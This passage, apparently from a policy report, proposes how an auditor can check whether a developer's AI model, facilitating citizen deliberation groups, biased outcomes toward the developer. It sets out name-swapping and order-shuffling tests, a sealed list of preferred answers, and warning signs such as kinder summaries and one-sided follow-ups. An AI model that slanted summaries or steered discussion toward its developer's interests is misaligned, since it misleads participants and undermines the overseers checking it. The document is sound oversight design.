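| Audit | Auditor appointed by the board | Full report and conflicts of interest |
| Respond | Developer, within 90 days | Reasons for each refusal or change, and test results |

Members may talk about their health or other private matters, so the organizer should give full transcripts only to the auditor and publish versions that don't identify anyone.

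The ten human-led groups provide only a rough substitution test. If changes of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and people in the same group move slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one point. The clearest changes in Meta's 2023 forum were roughly that size, so the test could easily miss a smaller but still important bias.

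Repeated tests can partly fill this gap. Before the event, the auditor could copy transcripts of pilot discussions, replace the developer's name with a rival's in half the copies, and ask the model to summarize both versions. The auditor could also shuffle the order of members' remarks, since Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that order affects models' summaries and that minority views tend to get too little space in them.

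The auditor also needs to know which answers would suit the developer. This isn't obvious, because fewer refusals might please customers while more refusals might reduce legal risk. Before the members meet, the developer should give the auditor a sealed statement of the answers it hopes for. The developer could lie in the statement, so the auditor should compare it with the assistant's current rules.

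Several signs should then lead the auditor to discount the result:

- The developer changed the model or its instructions during the event, or parts of the record are missing. The auditor should disregard the groups that the model facilitated.
- Those groups ended clearly closer to the developer's preferred answers than the human-led groups did. The human-led groups then give the better estimate, though a less precise one.
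- Summaries became kinder when the transcript named the developer instead of a rival.
- The model followed up arguments for one side more often than members raised them, or one side had to correct its summaries much more often.
- People who distrust AI left the model's groups at a higher rate than the human-led ones.
- The board's critics had objected to the remit or briefing, and the organizer hadn't published their objections. This affects all 30 groups, including those with human facilitators.

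High satisfaction scores shouldn't be a reason to dismiss any of these signs. A result that pleases the company isn't by itself a sign of bias, since members may agree with the company.

Much of this auditing is necessary only because the developer's own model facilitates. With human facilitators or Stanford's platform, the organizer could skip the name-swapping tests and most of the checks on the model's wording. The developer would lose a chance to demonstrate its product, but the result would be easier to check and believe.
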